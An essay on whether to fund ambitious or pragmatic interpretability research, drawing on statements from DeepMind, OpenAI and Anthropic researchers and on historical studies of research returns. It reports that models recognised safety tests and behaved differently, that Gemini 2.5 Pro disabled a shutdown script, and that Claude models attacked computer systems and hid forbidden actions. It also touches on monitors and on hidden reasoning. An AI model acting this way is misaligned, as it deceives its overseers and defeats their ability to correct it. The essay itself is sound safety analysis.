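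## What the evidence supports when ambitious interpretability is defended

Even if AI companies spend too little on understanding their models, funders must still decide what kind of understanding to fund, and interpretability researchers disagree about that. On 1 December 2025, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that their team had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks and had turned to pragmatic interpretability. This means picking problems that matter for the safety of AGI (AI that can match people at most tasks) and measuring progress on them. Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, answered with a personal defence of the ambitious goal.

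### What each side argues

Nanda's team mainly regretted lacking a good way to tell whether its research was working. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping they would turn any of a network's activations (the numbers it computes as it runs) into a readable list of concepts. The team scored the autoencoders on how well they reproduced the activations using only a few concepts at a time. After six months of this, it had learned little about whether the original hope was right.

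They learned more when they tried the autoencoders on practical tasks. For example, they had predicted that a classifier built from the autoencoder's concepts would cope better with unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not. The team now ties its projects to a "proxy task", which can be measured on today's models and would show progress on an important problem. Researchers may still follow their curiosity, usually for about two weeks, but then they must either show that their insight helps with some task or deliberately decide to continue.

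Nanda began his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* with a case from Anthropic that had influenced him. In Anthropic's safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0 per cent of the time, because it had become good at recognising tests. Researchers did not have a full account of how the model works, but they found a pattern in its activations that corresponded to this recognition. When they subtracted the pattern, the model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time.

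Gao gives two reasons for wanting a full account anyway. First, it would help researchers choose between explanations that predict the same behaviour. For example, an honest model and a model that pretends to be honest until it is safe to stop may give identical answers. Gao compares studying behaviour to adding print statements to a faulty program, each of which reveals one fact, and understanding the mechanism to using a debugger, which exposes many wrong assumptions at once. Second, future AI will probably differ from today's, and engineers who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

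Gao also thinks the ambitious approach is making measurable progress. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit, a set of the network's parts that together produce the behaviour. It contained over two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, more than 1,500 channels in total. Gao's team has explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison favours the newer work, as Gao partly concedes, because his team trained new models designed to be easy to interpret. He also admits that every current technique scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding, and that full understanding may be impossible.

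A reader of Gao's essay objected that models absorb more of the world's detail than any human can hold in mind. Gao could lower the goal to answering particular questions with good but imperfect arguments, but the reader doubted that this would differ much from pragmatic interpretability.

The reader who cited Newton and Darwin against Nanda's team asked people to imagine the two scientists considering only plans that would work within ten years. Others replied that most progress comes from modest steps, and that open-ended curiosity also led to today's AI and its dangers.

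### The argument that history can test

In the essay, Gao argues that open-ended exploration produces a disproportionate share of breakthroughs. The studies of patents, drugs and national productivity are relevant to that argument, but not to whether a "debugger" for neural networks would expose a deceptive model.

Some evidence from within the field, including the Sonnet 4.5 case, shows that behaviour alone can mislead. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) give another example in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained one language model to describe another model's activations in words, and a second to reconstruct the activations from the description. Using this method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output did not mention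 this.

Researchers can sometimes explain a model's behavior without looking inside it. A Google DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, which looked like resistance to its operators. The team read the model's written reasoning and found confusion about whether finishing its task or shutting down took priority. When they told it that shutting down came first, it always complied.

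But written reasoning may be becoming less useful. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This strengthens Gao's premise that researchers will need to look inside models. It doesn't show that they need full understanding, since researchers caught Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 recognising tests while understanding only part of what the models were doing. Partial tools might fail against a model that hid its thoughts, and a reader of Gao's essay worried that an AI might encrypt them. That possibility is the best reason to want more than partial tools, and it holds even if breakthroughs are predictable.

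Gao's reasons fit poorly with the argument from Newton and Darwin, because he can say what full understanding is for, while that argument holds that nobody can say in advance what the most important research is for. Like Amodei, he is defending what the OECD calls oriented basic research, and the evidence on that kind of research differs from the evidence people usually cite for curiosity-driven research.

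### The four claims, applied

The argument from past breakthroughs needs all four claims listed at the start of this reference, and for each claim there is a different reason why the evidence does not extend to ambitious interpretability.

**Basic research has a high return.** Jones and Summers estimated that American research of all kinds returns an average of about $5 for each dollar spent, but a funder choosing between Gao's approach and Nanda's needs to know what one more researcher would add. NIH grants near the funding cut-off did about as well as better-ranked ones, so in medicine the marginal return may be close to the average. Nanda's team suspects that interpretability is different, because researchers enjoy curiosity-driven work and too many of them already do it. The team gives no count and says it finds the question hard to judge. The $5 average also leaves out any harm from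 research, and a better understanding of models might help companies build more powerful ones.

**Nobody can foresee its uses.** Azoulay and colleagues found that about half of the extra patents from NIH funding concerned diseases other than the one the money was for. The NIH can benefit from these patents because it funds research on every major disease, but a programme with a single purpose can't benefit in the same way. Unforeseen uses are therefore a good reason to fund a broad portfolio of science, but they give little reason to expect one project to solve a particular problem. If ambitious interpretability turned out to be useful for designing drugs but useless for detecting deception, it might repay its cost many times over without achieving the AI safety goal it was funded for.

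**The evidence doesn't clearly show that choosing research by its expected use does worse.** Li and colleagues found that grants for work the NIH had requested led to patents at about the same rate as grants scientists had proposed themselves, and to slightly more drugs. The high returns on basic research don't settle the question, because sponsors commissioned much of that research. The study of Howard Hughes scientists is the best evidence that choosing by expected use does worse, but it measured citations rather than uses.

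The evidence is more favorable to basic research with a purpose. In Project Retrosight, the five basic projects with the most impact outside academia all had a clear clinical motivation. The sample was tiny, but this kind of research is the closest historical match for what Gao proposes, closer than Newton's work.

**Findings about past science may not hold for a new field.** In Mansfield's survey, the share of new products that depended on recent academic research ranged from 1 per cent in oil to 27 per cent in drugs. If results don't carry over between two established industries, there is little reason to expect them to hold in a field whose main techniques are a few years old. The return could be higher, because young fields may have more easy discoveries left, or lower, because they lack the engineers, companies and neighbouring sciences that turned older discoveries into products.

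### How long the wait might be

Someone could accept all of these objections and still think the research would be worthwhile given enough time. The historical lags therefore matter, though the studies measured them between different points.

| What the study measured | Lag |
|---|---|
| Last academic finding to new product, seven industries (Mansfield) | 7 years |
| The same, drug companies only (Mansfield) | about 9 years |
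| Increase in federal nondefence research to a clear rise in productivity (Fieldhouse and Mertens) | 8 to 15 years |
| Oldest to newest of four generations of papers on newborn care (Grant and colleagues) | 17 years |
| Typical nonmission research to the innovation that used it (TRACES) | 20 to 30 years |

The shortest and longest lags partly reflect how those studies were designed, so a sensible guess for a new field is between them.

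In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. On that view, even three years is a generous deadline for research meant to make such systems safe. A ten-year deadline would make sense to someone who thinks the forecast is badly wrong.

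The table below estimates how much of the eventual benefit would arrive in time. Every input is an assumption. The lags follow a log-normal distribution with a median of 7 or 17 years, and about two-thirds of payoffs arrive between half and twice the median. The lower rows assume that AI cuts either the whole lag or half of it to a tenth of its length.

| Median lag | Effect of AI | Within 3 years | Within 10 years |
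|---|---|---|---|
| 7 years | None | 11% | 70% |
| 17 years | None | 0.6% | 22% |
| 7 years | Half of the lag ten times shorter | 36% | 92% |
| 17 years | Half of the lag ten times shorter | 5% | 54% |
| 7 years | Whole lag ten times shorter | 98% | over 99% |
| 17 years | Whole lag ten times shorter | 79% | 99% |

If AI doesn't shorten the lags, almost no payoffs arrive within three years when the median lag is 17 years, and only about a ninth do when it is 7 years. With a wider spread, in which two-thirds of payoffs arrive between a third of the median and three times the median, those shares would rise to 6 per cent and 22 per cent, because more payoffs would arrive very early or very late.

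The assumed delay between research and use may be too long for interpretability. A new drug has to go through trials and a new alloy needs a factory, but a research team inside an AI company can use a new method the week it works. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already used their method to audit a model before publishing it.

Historical lags may also be too optimistic, because they run from a finding to its use, and ambitious interpretability doesn't have its main finding yet. A forecast has to include the wait for a full account of a large model as well as the time it takes to make that account useful. Nobody has a good estimate of that wait, and the historical studies can't provide one.

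### Four replies

Defenders of ambitious interpretability can concede that the historical argument is weak and still have something to say.

They can say that a field should diversify. A reader of Gao's essay was glad that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were taking complementary approaches, and Arrow made a similar case for starting with a wide variety of projects when little is known. The reply is sound. Suppose ten teams using pragmatic methods have a 40 per cent chance of preventing some disaster, and nine teams have a 38 per cent chance. If the tenth team tries for full understanding instead, and has an independent 5 per cent chance of preventing the disaster that way, the overall chance rises to about 41 per cent:

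1 − (0.62 × 0.95) = 0.41

The switch is worth making as long as the tenth team's chance is above about 3 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the argument only requires that the tenth pragmatic team adds little, not that breakthroughs are unpredictable. Nanda's team agrees that some of the field should pursue the ambitious goal, so the disagreement is about how many teams should do so, and the case for one more gets stronger each time a large team leaves. But Arrow also advised dropping the less promising projects as results come in, so diversification is a reason to continue an approach, but not to keep it at its original size.

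Defenders can also say that the research is cheap, because it often uses small models that need little computing power. If a team costs $10 million a year for five years, and a disaster would cost the world $10 trillion, the team is worth the money if it lowers the chance of disaster by 0.0005 percentage points. But almost any serious safety project could claim that much, and the scarce resource is people who are good at this work. If the same team would lower the risk by 0.001 points through ambitious interpretability and by 0.01 points through monitoring, both projects would easily be worth the money, but choosing the first would give up nine-tenths of the benefit.

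The reply that AI will shorten the lags changes the numbers most. One reader of Gao's essay argued for judging an agenda by where it could lead after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of AI labour added. In the table, if AI speeds up everything tenfold, even the 17-year lag mostly fits within three years.

But the AI progress that would speed up interpretability research also sets its deadline. AI that can do ten years of interpretability research in one can presumably do the same for research that makes models more capable, and it arrives at about the time the safety work is supposed to be finished. Pragmatic research would speed up too, so the speed-up alone doesn't favour either side. The speed-up also weakens the case for starting now, because if AI will soon do the work ten times faster, a year of human effort today saves about five weeks of work later. Some early work is worth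 more than that, such as designing measures of understanding that AI systems doing the research couldn't easily game, but that would be a narrower programme than the one Gao describes.

Finally, defenders can say that proxy tasks reward good scores instead of understanding. Nanda's team accepts this danger and gives the example of a lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now", which would do well on a benchmark and fail against real deception. But ambitious researchers also use scores to measure their progress, including the autoencoder scores from which Nanda's team learned so little in 2024. A proxy task can also test understanding directly, as when Anthropic's researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and other researchers tried to discover it.

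This reply is a stronger argument against frequent checking than against any checking. The Hughes scientists, whose funder tolerated early failure, had more flops and more hits, and a two-week limit would presumably discourage both. Nanda and his colleagues say that Lindsey's own team follows its curiosity until it works out what is going on, and uses measurable tasks mostly to confirm the answer at the end. They consider the team unusually successful but think most researchers would not succeed with this approach.

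### The field's own record

The best evidence about ambitious interpretability may be the experience of the people who tried it. The main project of Anthropic's interpretability team had long been to break networks down into understandable components and describe how these interact. In December 2026 Lindsey said that over the past year the team had moved towards research likely to help with safety either immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The change was gradual, and Anthropic had already said on a web page about the team that it was increasingly applying its methods to real models.

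Lindsey's reasons are mostly about growing demand. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so. Written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide, so someone has to build monitors that read activations directly. Lindsey also reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

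This evidence has advantages that studies of drugs and weapons lack. It concerns interpretability itself, so it requires no extrapolation from medicine or the space race. It includes failures, because a team that gives up reports what didn't work. The people making the judgement knew the costs and had seen unpublished results. They also had reasons to reach the opposite conclusion, since they had spent years on the ambitious programme and tied their reputations to it.

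It is still only moderately strong. Suppose someone thought there was a 20 per cent chance that the ambitious programme would succeed within ten years. Suppose also that a company team would make this change 90 per cent of the time if the programme were failing, and 50 per cent of the time even if it were on track, because urgent problems had come up. The news should then lower the estimate from 20 to about 12 per cent:

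(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.12

The 50 per cent is a guess, but it should be fairly high. Companies in a race have little reason to wait for slow research, and most of Lindsey's reasons would apply even if the ambitious work were going well.

Google DeepMind's change a year earlier is not fully independent evidence either, because Lindsey commented on drafts of both Nanda's essay and Gao's, and Nanda's team drew heavily on the work of Lindsey's team. The record is also short. A review conducted a few years into the research behind magnetic ferrites or the contraceptive pill would have found very little benefit.

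There is one forecast that hindsight can't have distorted. A critic who responded to Nanda's essay said he had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of safety research priorities because he was already sceptical, and that the outcome was entirely foreseeable. One correct prediction is weak evidence, since a field with many critics will usually contain one who turns out to be right. But it counts slightly against the idea that nobody can tell in advance which research will disappoint.

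The change of direction hasn't ended basic research at Anthropic. Lindsey's list of current work includes basic science on how models think and how they generalise from their training. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), published in August 2026 by three of the company's researchers, takes up the ambitious hope of reading a network like a computer program. One obstacle is that a network seems to pack more concepts into its connections than it has room for, which leaves some strong connections that do nothing useful. Turner and colleagues studied this problem in a single-layer model, which is a sensible place to start but much simpler than the models Anthropic sells.

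The most hopeful recent evidence for ambitious interpretability comes from *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata from the startup Goodfire. Researchers built sparse autoencoders because most of them believed the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks store unrelated concepts in the same neurons. In one well-known example, a network seemed to store its concept of a car among neurons for dogs. Cammarata, who found that example with Chris Olah in 2019, now thinks they misread it. In a project he started at OpenAI in 2023, about 1.7 per cent of a language model's neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure. In a preliminary audit of a modern open model, Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90 per cent have one main function, counting a neuron's two directions separately.

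These two figures are not directly comparable, because the models, tools and definitions all changed. Cammarata says the exact number depends on what counts as one job, and asks readers to treat the essay as a working hypothesis. His employer also sells interpretability tools. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, describes further results from Goodfire. Switching off the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations in one type of model made its predictions only 2.9 per cent worse, which suggests that relatively few neurons matter at any moment. Testingthewaters also points out that nobody outside the big companies knows whether this holds for their unpublished designs, but expects at least some of the work to transfer.

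If Cammarata is right, his work supports both sides of the argument about curiosity-driven research. He returned to a question that most of the field considered closed and found something the larger teams had missed, as defenders of open-ended research would predict. That is also a good argument for diversification. But the field had spent years building tools to solve a problem that may not have existed, partly because of one example that nobody had checked carefully enough. Testing against practical tasks might have exposed the mistake sooner, which is Nanda's complaint.

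Investors, at least, have not given up on the ambitious goal. OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. An acquisition might bring the work more money and computing power, but it would also put Cammarata and Gao in the same company, leaving the field with one fewer independent team.

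Researchers can test Cammarata's hypothesis soon. If most neurons in a large model are readable, then people who read them should be able to find a deliberately planted fault faster or more reliably than people using autoencoders, text descriptions of activations or the model's written reasoning. Nanda's team has said it would welcome a complex method that verifiably works. Success on this test, in a model of the size companies deploy, would be better evidence of the value of ambitious interpretability than another example from the history of physics.
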